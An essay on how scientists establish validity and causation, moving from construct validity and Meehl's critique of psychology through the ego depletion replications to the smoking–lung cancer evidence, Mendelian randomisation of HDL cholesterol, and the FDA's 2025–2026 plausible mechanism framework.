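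Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct is at best "adopted" and never shown to be correct, so a test could be valid for people who accept a theory and not for those who reject it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the world, and correlations are at most evidence of it.

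Borsboom's conditions can fail separately. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, notes that people may be confident that a trait exists without being sure that it causes a device's readings. The same doubt applies to a feature labelled "deception". Borsboom's definition provides no way to check for this causal link, and in another paper Borsboom and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of how we can know that a test is valid. Someone who accepts their definition would still use Campbell and Fiske's matrix, but would also want an experiment that changes only the attribute. Shoe size would fail that experiment, but it would also fail a comparison among children of the same age, so a careful network of correlations can catch some of the errors that worried Borsboom.

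### Why a larger sample can make a test easier

Meehl became one of the harshest critics of how psychologists tested their theories. Psychologists usually predict that one group will score higher than another, then check whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would be unlikely if none really existed. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, objected that in psychology there is almost always some difference. He and David Lykken were analysing data on more than 55,000 Minnesota school-leavers, with 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. About 900 pairs of variables, or 91% of the total, were significantly related, though hardly anyone had a theory about most of these relations.

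If some difference always exists, a large enough sample will detect it, and a worthless theory has an even chance of predicting its direction. Meehl compared this to a meteorologist correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

Some invented numbers show how the sample matters. A theory predicts that one group will score higher, and if the theory is true the difference is half a standard deviation, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the theory is worthless, there is still a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, equally likely to go either way. With 50 people in each group and the usual 5% threshold, a true theory passes about 80% of the time and a worthless one about 7%, a likelihood ratio of 11. With 5,000 in each group, a true theory always passes and a worthless one passes 50% of the time,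 so the ratio falls to 2. The better experiment provides worse evidence, as long as the researcher looks only at the direction. (The statistician's blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) admits to having missed this point before, although Meehl put it in italics in his first paragraph.)

Physicists don't have this problem because their theories usually predict a value, so a more precise measurement leaves less room for a false theory to pass. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) illustrated the difference with an imaginary theory of the weather. Predicting some rain in April, or more rain in April than in May, would impress nobody, but people would take the theory seriously if it named the seven days on which rain would fall and got the number of inches about right on each. Psychologists can seldom make such precise predictions, but Meehl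 thought they could at least predict an order of sizes or the shape of a curve. In reply, Serlin and Lapsley's *Rationality in Psychological Research* proposed a "good-enough" principle, under which researchers say beforehand how close to the prediction a result has to come.

Meehl also attacked a common shortcut in validating constructs. Suppose two tests are meant to measure two different constructs, and each test correlates 0.40 with its own construct. A psychologist finds that the tests also correlate 0.40 with each other and concludes that the constructs are related. But even if the constructs were identical, they would by themselves produce a correlation of only 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 between the tests. The rest must come from something else the tests share, such as their method, and the entire correlation might.

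Meehl was less strict than Popper about failed predictions. To study the effect of social fear on vision, a psychologist might pick shy young men by questionnaire and have an attractive, hostile assistant frighten them. If the experiment finds no effect, the problem may be the questionnaire or the assistant rather than the theory. Meehl admitted that he would not necessarily abandon his own theory of schizophrenia after a similar failure, and that this looked like "heads I win, tails you lose". He still thought a successful numerical prediction would support both the theory and its auxiliary assumptions, because errors in unrelated assumptions would be unlikely to cancel out so exactly. That seems reasonable for a precise prediction, but a prediction of direction alone is often right by luck.

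### Ego depletion

Meehl complained that psychologists rarely refute theories and mostly lose interest in them. Ego depletion is a partial exception, because its supporters and critics spent years trying to settle whether it exists. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and his colleagues left hungry students in a room with fresh chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. Those students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been free to eat the cookies lasted about 19. Baumeister explained the difference with a construct, a limited resource that nobody observed but that self-control was supposed to draw on. He proposed that resisting the cookies had used some of it up.

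By 2010, Martin Hagger and his colleagues had combined 198 comparisons from 83 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. At that size, about 73% of rested people do better than the average depleted person. But they could include only the studies they could find, and journals prefer positive results. In 2014 Michael McCullough, who wrote the blog post on validity, and Evan Carter argued that the smaller studies showed signs of this bias and that the true effect might be zero.

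*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) then tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories using one procedure. Participants in the depletion group watched words on a screen and pressed a key for words with an "e", unless another vowel was close to it. The control group responded to every "e". Both groups then did a task that required them to ignore distracting digits. The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, far below 0.62.

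Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the computer task was a poor way to deplete self-control, because it left out a phase in which participants first form the habit they must later resist. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* granted that psychologists had used this task less than older ones, but doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it after a positive result. This is Duhem's problem again, because the negative result could be blamed on either the theory or the task. To their credit, Baumeister and Vohs also announced their own replication.

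Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, recruited 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures chosen to represent the theory. The effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times more probable under the hypothesis of no effect than under that of an effect of around 0.30, so someone who began with even odds between the two should give the effect a probability of 20%.

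There may still be a small effect. When Vohs and colleagues included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect was significant at d = 0.08, and the data were about equally probable under both hypotheses. Twelve other laboratories had people name the ink colours of misleading colour words and then look away from flashes on a screen. According to *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), the 1,775 participants showed an effect of 0.10, or 0.16 without those who may have responded at random. Someone who predicted only that depleted people would do worse could call this a success, which is what Meehl warned about. An effect of 0.10 also doesn't vindicate the early experiments, because detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 people in each group, and the cookie experiment had 67 people altogether.

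Even a reliable drop in performance would not be good evidence of a depleted resource, since bored people also do worse. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defender of the theory says that people conserve their remaining energy rather than run out of it. This fits the observation that tired people can perform well when paid, but it also makes the theory harder to refute unless its defenders specify when people will conserve energy. Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but the analysis was exploratory, so by Cronbach and Meehl's rule the result must be tested on new data.

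### Deciding before seeing the data

The teams behind these replications preregistered them, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Readers can then see whether a team chose an outcome or excluded participants only afterwards, which makes the dredging that Mayo described easier to spot. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so authors have less reason to want a positive one.

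Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Many registered reports retest findings that people already doubt, which could explain part of the gap, but the rate was only 50% among those that tested new hypotheses.

There is weaker evidence that preregistration helps when no journal has committed to publishing the results. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed, but they reported positive results about as often, and their effects were no smaller. A prominent 2023 paper reported that new findings replicated well when laboratories used rigorous practices,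 including preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in 2024, partly because its authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim.

So the promise to publish probably matters more than the preregistered plan, although no one has randomly assigned enough studies to each format to be sure. Neither fixes a bad measure, and neither does a large sample. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that even a replicable test of a theory can mislead if its measures lack construct validity.

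### Asking people why

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their behaviour. If they could, psychologists would have less need for indirect methods of validation. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and 40% chose the pair on the far right while 12% chose the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

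In another study, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to answer Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, with a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way.

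Critics replied that this is too sweeping. Someone who solves a sum aloud can often report the steps accurately, and position on a table affects only the average choice, so an individual shopper who denied its influence may have been right. Still, a sincere and plausible account of one's reasons is weak evidence when the same person would probably have given it anyway. (Language models' stated reasons raise a similar problem.)

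### Adversarial collaboration

Experts who might disagree about what a failed prediction means can try to settle the question before anyone runs the experiment. In an adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized, supporters of rival theories design a study together and write down which results would count against each side. Baumeister and Vohs would have found it harder to reject the 2016 procedure if they had first agreed in writing that it was a fair test.

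The best-known recent example is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the human brain. Laboratories aligned with neither theory showed 256 people images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

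Each theory passed some tests. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as integrated information theory predicted. Frontal areas carried information about the kind of image and briefly synchronised with visual areas, as workspace theory predicted.

Each theory also failed a prediction that its supporters had considered important. Integrated information theory required sustained synchrony among areas at the back of the brain while the image was visible, and the researchers did not find it. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of frontal activity when the image disappeared, because the content of consciousness changes at that moment. That burst was mostly missing. The frontal areas also did not carry information about some details that people plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned.

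Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the sustained activity at the back of the brain and suggested that the electrodes covered too little of the relevant areas to detect the synchrony. Workspace theorists pointed out that participants could see every image clearly, so the study could not use unseen images to separate conscious from unconscious processing. Both replies may be correct, but both sides had approved the design. The agreement at least put the failures on record, and anyone can now check whether the excuses lead to new predictions that succeed.

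The study also started a dispute. The consortium announced its first results in June 2023, and that September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the press presented it as a leading, well-tested theory when experiments had tested only selected auxiliary claims. The theory's central claim implies that some simple grids of logic gates would be conscious even while doing nothing, and no one knows how to check that. The philosopher David Chalmers also sees many problems in the theory, but he thought the charge of pseudoscience was wildly out of proportion.

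In 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer version of the criticism, along with a reply from Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and his colleagues. The theory's defenders often cite a measure it inspired, which helps doctors detect consciousness in unresponsive patients. Doctors stimulate the brain magnetically and record how complex the response is. But the measure could work just as well if the theory were false, because many theories predict more complex responses in a conscious brain.

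The critics seem right that activity at the back of the brain is weak evidence for the theory's central claim, since someone who rejects the claim could expect the same activity. But this doesn't make the theory pseudoscience, because its supporters named a result that would count against them, and the experiment produced that result. A more serious objection, known as the unfolding argument, is that no experiment relying on what people say or do could test the central claim.

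## The view that converging evidence can replace the missing experiment, as in biomedicine

Psychologists need indirect evidence because they can't observe anxiety directly. Epidemiologists, who study what causes disease in populations, can observe both smoking and lung cancer, but they can't run the experiment that would test whether one causes the other. They would have to pick teenagers at random, make half of them smoke for forty years and stop the rest from starting. Doctors became convinced that smoking causes lung cancer without this experiment, by comparing studies that had different weaknesses.

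### Smoking and lung cancer

Most of the early evidence came from case-control studies, which start with people who have a disease and compare their past with that of similar people who don't. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) mentioned several small ones. In one American study, 14.6% of 82 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 23.9% of 522 men with certain other cancers. Doll and Hill thought that none of these studies was conclusive, but that all of them linked smoking to lung cancer. In their own much larger study of London hospital patients, 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other diseases. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer, which is an odds ratio of 14.

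Studies of the same kind can agree because they share a flaw. Patients who know they have lung cancer may remember smoking more than they did, and interviewers may press them harder. Doll and Hill could check for such bias because some of the patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. These patients' reported smoking resembled that of the comparison group. If biased interviews had produced the difference between the lung cancer patients and the comparison group, these patients should have reported heavier smoking too.

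In 1951 Doll and Hill began a cohort study of more than 40,000 British doctors. In a cohort study, researchers record people's habits and then track who falls ill. After a few years, the annual death rate from lung cancer per 100,000 doctors was 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. Doctors who had given up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued. Faulty memory can't explain these results, because the doctors described their smoking before they became ill.

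The committee that reported on smoking to the US Surgeon General in 1964 had 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the case-control studies together give an odds ratio of 5.43, though individual studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. In the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. Two studies by a tobacco company had found no excess deaths among its workers, many of whom smoked heavily. The committee dismissed both studies because they compared the general population with people healthy enough to work, and didn't record who smoked.

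### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's arithmetic

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish randomised experiments, objected that a cohort study could not rule out a common cause. A gene might make people want to smoke and also make them prone to lung cancer, in which case smokers would get more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. Fisher was a consultant to the tobacco industry, but he did have some evidence that genes affect smoking. In a set of German twins, smoking habits differed clearly in 12 of 51 identical pairs and in 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. He had no evidence that the same genes cause cancer.

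Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), replied by working out how strong the hidden cause would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a fraction p₁ of smokers and a fraction p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

R = [1 + (r − 1)p₁] / [1 + (r − 1)p₀]

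R can't exceed p₁/p₀, however large r is. (Multiplying out R ≤ p₁/p₀ leaves p₀ ≤ p₁, which is true whenever smokers carry the gene more often than nonsmokers.) So a gene that fully explains a ninefold risk must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. R can't exceed r either, so the gene must also multiply the risk at least ninefold.

Even a gene that multiplies the risk by 20 and is carried by 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers gives a ratio of only 18.1/2.9, or about 6.2. If only 5% of non-smokers carry it, the gene can produce the ninefold ratio, but it must still multiply the risk by about 19. Fisher's twin data contained no sign of a gene that divides smokers from non-smokers so sharply. To explain the risk among the heaviest smokers in the study of doctors, which was about 24 times that of non-smokers, the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common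 in them as in non-smokers.

This doesn't prove that no such gene exists. But Fisher's suggestion couldn't be refuted while nobody said how common the gene was, and the inequality gave it a consequence people could check. The argument is weaker for smaller effects. A hidden cause that explains a 30% higher risk need be only 1.3 times as common in the exposed group, and most effects epidemiologists study today are closer to 30% than to ninefold. *The impossible confounder* uses a weaker version of the inequality to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for the apparent effect of COVID-19 vaccines.

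According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the genetic explanation failed in the 1950s because lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and a population's genes don't change that fast. Such a trend is very poor evidence on its own that smoking causes lung cancer, since many other things also became more common in the twentieth century, but it was strong evidence against the genetic explanation. A more direct test compared identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more lung cancer in the smokers, but it came in 1996, too late to affect the debate.

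A few people still doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, noted that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen at about the same time in men and women, although women took up cigarettes some 30 years later. Better diagnosis would explain this. The objection was fair, but later figures counted against it. Men's death rates in Britain soon began to fall while women's continued to rise, which fits the later spread of smoking among women.

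Waiting until nobody doubted the case against smoking would also have done harm. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, accepted that nobody would ever prove the case mathematically. He thought that action against smoking required strong signs that smoking was an important cause, and a very low probability that something else was the main one. In his view, each failed attempt to clear smoking lowered that probability. This reasoning holds only if people have made serious attempts, and the tobacco industry had strong reasons to make them.

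### Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had worked on the smoking studies, listed nine aspects of an association that people should consider before calling it causal. They apply to smoking and lung cancer roughly as follows.

| Viewpoint | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Strength | Heavy smokers died of it about 24 times as often as non-smokers |
| Consistency | Different kinds of study in several countries agreed |
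| Specificity | Poor, because smokers also died more often of many other diseases |
| Temporality | The doctors reported their smoking before they fell ill |
| Biological gradient | Death rates rose with the number of cigarettes |
| Plausibility | Tobacco tar produced tumours on the skin of mice |
| Coherence | Lung cancer became common after cigarettes did |
| Experiment | Smokers who gave up had a lower risk (though they chose to give up) |
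| Analogy | Nickel refiners, who breathed in other harmful substances, also got lung cancer |

Hill refused to turn his nine considerations for judging causation into "hard and fast rules of evidence", a phrase quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* reports his warning that none of the nine could prove or disprove causation. Many people later used them as a checklist anyway, which *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls ironic.

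A checklist would work badly because a rival explanation can satisfy several items at once. Suppose Fisher's gene disposed people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and those it disposed most strongly to cancer also smoked the most. Smoking would then have a strong, consistent association with cancer, with a gradient, but none of these three findings would help distinguish the gene from the cigarettes as the cause. A real cause can also fail an item, as smoking did with specificity. Critics of the smoking studies complained that smoking seemed to cause too many diseases to be a real cause of any, but there was no good reason to expect smoke, a mixture of thousands of chemicals, to cause only one.

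In discussing consistency, Hill said that repeating exactly the same kind of study does not always strengthen the evidence much, and that he gave more weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways".

### Studies with unrelated biases

Epidemiologists now call this use of converging evidence triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are assumed to be largely unrelated. Such approaches are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. They must address the same causal question, and researchers must say what could bias each one and, where possible, in which direction.

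Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when their likely biases run in opposite directions. Suppose researchers want to know whether some food causes bowel cancer. If they compare bowel cancer patients with healthy people, the patients may over-report foods with a bad reputation, which would make the food look more dangerous than it is. If they compare bowel cancer patients with patients who have other cancers, this bias should be smaller, but the food may cause those cancers too, which would make it look safer than it is. An association that appears in both comparisons is hard to attribute to either bias.

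Lawlor and colleagues don't count analysing one dataset with five statistical techniques as triangulation, because an unmeasured difference between the groups may distort all five results. Even two very different studies can share a flaw. For example, statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some people are born with a less active version of that enzyme. If reducing the enzyme's activity also affects the heart in some way that doesn't involve LDL cholesterol, researchers will wrongly attribute that effect to LDL cholesterol in both a statin trial and a study of those people.

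An example from Lawlor and colleagues shows how much judgement is still needed to interpret converging evidence. Three approaches estimated how much a 10 mmHg reduction in systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of heart disease: a set of cohorts with 958,074 people, a set of drug trials with 109,797, and a genetic study. All three showed that lower pressure reduces the risk, but the genetic estimate was the largest and the trial estimate the smallest. Lawlor and colleagues had expected the known biases to exaggerate the effect in the cohorts and trials, so bias could not easily explain this order. Length of exposure could explain it, because the trials lasted about 5 years on average and the cohorts 13, while people have their genes for life.

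This explanation is sensible, but the three results it reconciled were already known, so by Lakatos's standard it still needs a successful new prediction, for instance that longer trials will find larger effects. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the approaches in advance and conducting them together, which makes it harder to pick studies that happen to agree.

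### Genes in place of a trial

The genetic approach is called Mendelian randomisation. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one, more or less at random. If one version of a gene raises the level of some substance in the blood, the people who inherit it are in effect assigned to a higher level from conception, much as some people in a trial are assigned to a drug. Their genes don't depend on whether they later exercise or see a doctor.

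HDL cholesterol became the best-known case. HDL particles carry cholesterol away from the artery walls, so people call it "good" cholesterol. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks. *CANHEART* cites an observational odds ratio of 0.62 for each standard deviation of extra HDL cholesterol, or 38% lower odds. The strong association and sensible mechanism gave drug companies good reason to look for ways to raise HDL cholesterol levels.

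Benjamin Voight and his colleagues tested the idea in 2012 with a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* reports that the variant raises HDL cholesterol by about 0.29 standard deviations and has no effect on LDL cholesterol or triglycerides, the other main blood fats. If HDL cholesterol protects the heart as much as the observational studies suggest, the carriers' odds ratio for a heart attack should be 0.62 to the power 0.29, or 0.87. Among more than 100,000 people, the observed odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

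That interval only just excludes 0.87, so the result is less decisive than its reputation suggests. If the estimate's error follows a normal curve, the result is about ten times more probable if HDL cholesterol has no effect than if it has the predicted effect. The team also combined 14 common variants into a genetic score. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* reports that they tested it on 12,482 people who had had a heart attack and 41,331 who had not. A standard deviation of extra HDL cholesterol from these variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), an interval that excludes 0.62. The same method could detect a harmful blood fat, since a standard deviation of extra LDL cholesterol gave an odds ratio of 2.13, higher than the observational 1.54.

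The conclusion rests on three assumptions. The first is that the variant changes the exposure, which researchers can check. The second is that the variant has no link with other causes of the disease. This can fail if a variant is more common in an ethnic group that has more heart disease for other reasons, so researchers compare people of similar ancestry. The third and most troublesome is that the variant affects the disease only through the exposure. Many genes affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, and no test can fully rule it out. A lifelong difference in exposure may also have a different effect from a pill started at sixty, because the body may adapt to a level it has had since birth.

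Results for other genes are mixed. Danish researchers studied carriers of faulty versions of ABCA1, who have about 17 mg/dL less HDL cholesterol than other people. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that a difference of that size was associated with a 70% higher risk of heart disease in one of their cohorts, but the carriers' odds ratio was 0.93. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes a rare variant of SCARB1 that raises both HDL cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. It also describes two common variants that reduce the activity of a protein called CETP, raise HDL cholesterol and lower the risk, as the hypothesis predicts. But lower CETP activity also reduces LDL cholesterol, which could explain the lower risk.

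Here the missing experiment became possible when companies developed drugs that block CETP. In a trial of torcetrapib with about 15,000 patients, HDL cholesterol rose by 72%, but 93 people on the drug died, against 59 in the comparison group, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. Supporters of the HDL hypothesis could reply that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. Dalcetrapib raised blood pressure much less and increased HDL cholesterol by about 30%, but it did not prevent heart attacks. Niacin, an older drug, failed in two large trials. In 2017 anacetrapib did reduce major coronary events by 9%, about the reduction expected from its effect on LDL-type cholesterol.

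Each of these results could be explained away on its own. For example, the genetic variants may affect heart disease in other ways (pleiotropy), and torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. But it is unlikely that all of these explanations are correct and that raising HDL cholesterol helps after all. Triangulation therefore strengthens the conclusion, although most of the confidence probably comes from the trials.

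Some researchers now hypothesize that the kind of HDL particle matters, rather than the amount of cholesterol in it. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes genetic studies in which medium-sized particles seem protective and larger ones harmful. The new hypothesis has led to at least one risky prediction, that an infusion called CSL112 would protect patients by increasing the ability of HDL to remove cholesterol from cells. In 2024, a trial tested the infusion on more than 18,000 people who had just had a heart attack. Within 90 days, 4.8% of those on the infusion had another heart attack, had a stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 5.2% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

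### When a good mechanism misleads

Raising HDL was an expensive disappointment, but treatments based on other plausible mechanisms have killed people. After a heart attack, patients who often have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, usually from a much worse rhythm disturbance. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. They understood how the drugs worked and could see on a patient's heart tracing that the beats had gone.

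The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. It admitted only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the first step of the mechanism had been confirmed in every participant. The trial then assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%) had died, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but apparently made fatal rhythm disturbances more likely.

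No amount of evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats would have revealed this, because that evidence was about equally likely whether the drugs saved patients or killed them.

Hormone therapy for women after menopause is a harder case, because the observational studies and the mechanism agreed. Oestrogen lowers LDL cholesterol and raises HDL cholesterol. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort, women taking hormones had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen with a progestin or to placebo. In 2002 its organisers stopped this part of the trial after about five years because the risks outweighed the benefits. Women on hormones had 29% more coronary heart disease in the first report and 24% more in the final one. (The absolute difference was small, about 7 extra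 cases per 10,000 women a year in the first report.)

One explanation for the conflict is that women who chose hormones were on average already richer and healthier. If so, the observational evidence and the mechanism were two weak arguments that happened to agree. Another explanation is how the nurses' data were grouped. The nurses answered questionnaires every two years, so a woman who started hormones and soon had a heart attack could still appear in the data as a non-user. Those listed as current users were disproportionately women who had got through the early months without trouble, and in the trial the extra risk was greatest in the first year.

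Miguel Hernán and his colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data in 2008 as if they came from a trial. In this method, now called target trial emulation, researchers specify the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then imitate it with existing records. Hernán's team compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, followed both groups from the same starting point, and kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped hormones. In this analysis, new users had 42% more coronary heart disease in the first two years, though the confidence interval ran from 8% less to 120% more. Over the whole period the hazard ratio was 0.96, so the apparent protection had nearly disappeared.

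The reanalysis brought the nurses' results much closer to the trial's without any new data, which suggests that the earlier design caused part of the gap. But the team knew the trial's result when it began, and an emulation can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Researchers have since compared emulated and real trials more systematically.

Hernán and colleagues attributed much of the remaining gap to timing, since most of the nurses had started hormones sooner after menopause than the women in the trial. Oestrogen may protect healthy arteries and harm diseased ones. Lawlor and colleagues note that nobody raised this possibility until after the trial results were reported. Among nurses who started within ten years of menopause the hazard ratio was 0.84, compared with 1.12 among the rest, but a difference that large could be due to chance. In a later trial, oestrogen slowed the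 thickening of artery walls in women who started it early but not in those who started late. This supports the timing explanation, but artery thickness is only a stand-in for heart attacks, much as extra beats were for sudden death.

### What a mechanism can add

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to how often the disease occurs and evidence of a mechanism connecting the cause to the disease. A correlation alone might come from a hidden common cause, and a mechanism alone might have no overall effect because something else in the body counteracts it.

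Smoking is a test case for how strong this requirement should be. In the 1950s researchers knew that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice, but they could not follow the process from smoke to a damaged gene in a human lung. If "evidence of a mechanism" means some reason to think that one exists, the smoking case met the requirement. If it means knowing the details, governments would have had to wait decades to act, and the tobacco companies would have benefited from the delay. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* quotes a 2003 statement from British American Tobacco that the mechanism by which smoking causes disease had "not been scientifically established". The weaker reading of Russo and Williamson therefore seems much better.

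Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, set conditions in 2011 for trusting a mechanism when there is no good trial. The known chain must run all the way from the treatment to an outcome patients care about, with no important link missing. The argument must also allow for mechanisms working only some of the time and interacting with one another. The reasoning behind the drugs tested in CAST met neither condition, because nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prevents sudden death, and doctors already knew that drugs of this type could sometimes provoke dangerous rhythms. It is hard to recognise a complete chain beforehand, because the missing link is often one that nobody has thought of.

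### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

Some diseases affect too few people for a conventional trial, so doctors have to rely on their understanding of the mechanism. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not safely process protein because of faults in a single gene, CPS1. They designed a gene-editing therapy for his mutation, and no one else may ever need it. After treatment he could eat more protein while taking less medication. The doctors inferred from this that the editing had worked, because they judged a liver biopsy too risky.

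The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, needs a way to judge such a therapy. In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, Prasad and Makary (2025), two of the agency's leaders at the time, announced one in November 2025, using KJ's case as their example. In February 2026 the agency issued non-binding draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the draft keeps the existing approval pathways and legal standard, and describes how a company can provide the required "substantial evidence" when a randomised trial isn't feasible.

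A company has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and aim the therapy at it or at a closely connected step. It also needs a well-documented account of how the disease develops without treatment (its natural history). It must confirm that the therapy reached its target and show that patients' health or the course of their disease improved. For traditional approval, the FDA will accept a change in a biological marker in place of that improvement if the marker reliably predicts a benefit to patients.

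The evidence can be one well-controlled clinical study plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory data on the mechanism. The first study in humans may also be decisive. The comparison group can be untreated past patients. Becaris Publishing's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism framework* notes that the FDA also recommends observing each patient for a period before treatment. After approval, companies will probably have to keep collecting data on safety, and on effectiveness if the benefit might fade.

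CAST should make people wary of relying on confirmation that a drug reached its target, since its patients had all passed that test. The safeguard is the FDA's demand that patients' health also improve, and how much protection this gives depends on the disease's natural history. Suppose (with invented numbers) that three children receive a therapy and all improve, and that a working therapy helps each child with a probability of 80%. If 2% of untreated children improve, the likelihood ratio is (0.80/0.02)³ = 64,000. If 40% do, it is (0.80/0.40)³ = 8. Three patients can therefore provide overwhelming or modest evidence, and old records that exaggerate how badly untreated patients do can make modest evidence look overwhelming.

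Outside experts have criticised this requirement from both sides. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026) asked the FDA to specify that the natural history must be contemporary. This makes sense because ordinary care improves, and patients from twenty years ago may have done worse for that reason alone. Patient groups complained, in Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, that the requirement is vague and too demanding for many rare diseases, because nobody has followed enough untreated patients. Both complaints seem justified. When a trial is hardest to run, the natural history of the patients' disease is often poorly known too.

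It is also unclear how far evidence about one patient's therapy applies to another's, because the same gene can be faulty in many places and each fault may need its own editing molecule. The February draft lets companies add versions of a therapy for new mutations based on a well-supported mechanism. *Former officials propose changes to FDA’s plausible mechanism pathway* (Craven, 2026) reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and a former colleague wanted the agency to specify what evidence would justify adding them.

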